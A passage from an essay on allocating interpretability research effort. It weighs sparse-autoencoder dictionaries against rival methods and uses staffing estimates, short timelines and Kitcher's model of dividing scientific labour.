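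Companies will object that outsiders with this much access could leak weights, user data or trade secrets. Outsiders may doubt results that the company had to approve. Wu and O'Connor suggest requiring companies to share private research after a set period, which would let them keep a temporary advantage. The natural equivalent for interpretability is to publish dictionaries and the models they describe once the models are out of use. A dictionary is of limited use to outsiders without its model, because they cannot produce new activations to test it on. OpenAI could release GPT-4 with its 16-million-latent dictionary, for example, though publishing the weights would also let people misuse the model.

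### The case for concentrating

Dividing effort among methods also makes criticism harder. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) points out that scientists who have no agreed methods and standards cannot judge one another's work. Shared dictionaries have given interpretability researchers some common ground. Those who study the same latents can check one another's claims, and their criticisms apply to everyone's results, as Paulo and Belrose's did when they trained dictionaries with different random seeds. If the same people had used five unrelated decompositions, each would have had fewer critics. The field could keep most of these benefits while varying its methods if researchers agreed on which models to study and which tests to use.

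A diversity of methods could also make it easier to hide unfavorable results. Wu and O'Connor cite work showing that when scientists use many methods, an industry can fund the scientists whose findings suit it. An AI company with five ways to audit a model could report only one that found nothing worrying. To prevent this, companies could name their methods before an audit and publish every result.

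The shortage of people is a more serious objection. Shallow Review estimates that 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on dictionaries and related methods, so moving ten of them would be a noticeable loss. If every rival to dictionaries needed at least 20 people to make progress, the field could staff only a few. This is a reason to support a short list of rivals rather than give every proposed method an equal share. It is a weak reason to support none, since work on dictionaries probably has diminishing returns, and a seventieth SAE researcher is unlikely to add as much as a seventh researcher on parameter decomposition.

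Short timelines give the strongest reason to concentrate, because they limit how much work anyone can do before the results matter. In the worked example without starting costs, a funder with 2.5 units instead of 10 should give them all to A, because the first units spent on A are so productive that B never becomes the better use of the next one.

Kitcher reaches a similar conclusion about choosing between two theories when only one can be true. Let the likelier theory have probability q₁ and the other q₂. If everyone works on the likelier one, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides, it has a chance p of settling the question, which is worth a smaller amount, u₂. Dividing is better when

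pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

Suppose the likelier theory has a 60% chance of being true, and a divided community has a 50% chance of settling the question. Dividing is then better if settling the question is worth at least 40% as much as having everyone work on the right theory from the start. An answer that arrives too late to help with the next generation of models could easily be worth less than that.

Anthropic's team has made roughly this judgment about its own work by favouring research that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A deadline that short favours methods that are easy to start, such as using neurons or ready-made dictionaries. It doesn't particularly favour dictionaries, since linear probes usually detect known concepts at least as well and need far fewer resources. Parameter decomposition is harder to justify on that schedule. The case for it depends on some funder or laboratory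 expecting to still need a better decomposition in several years.
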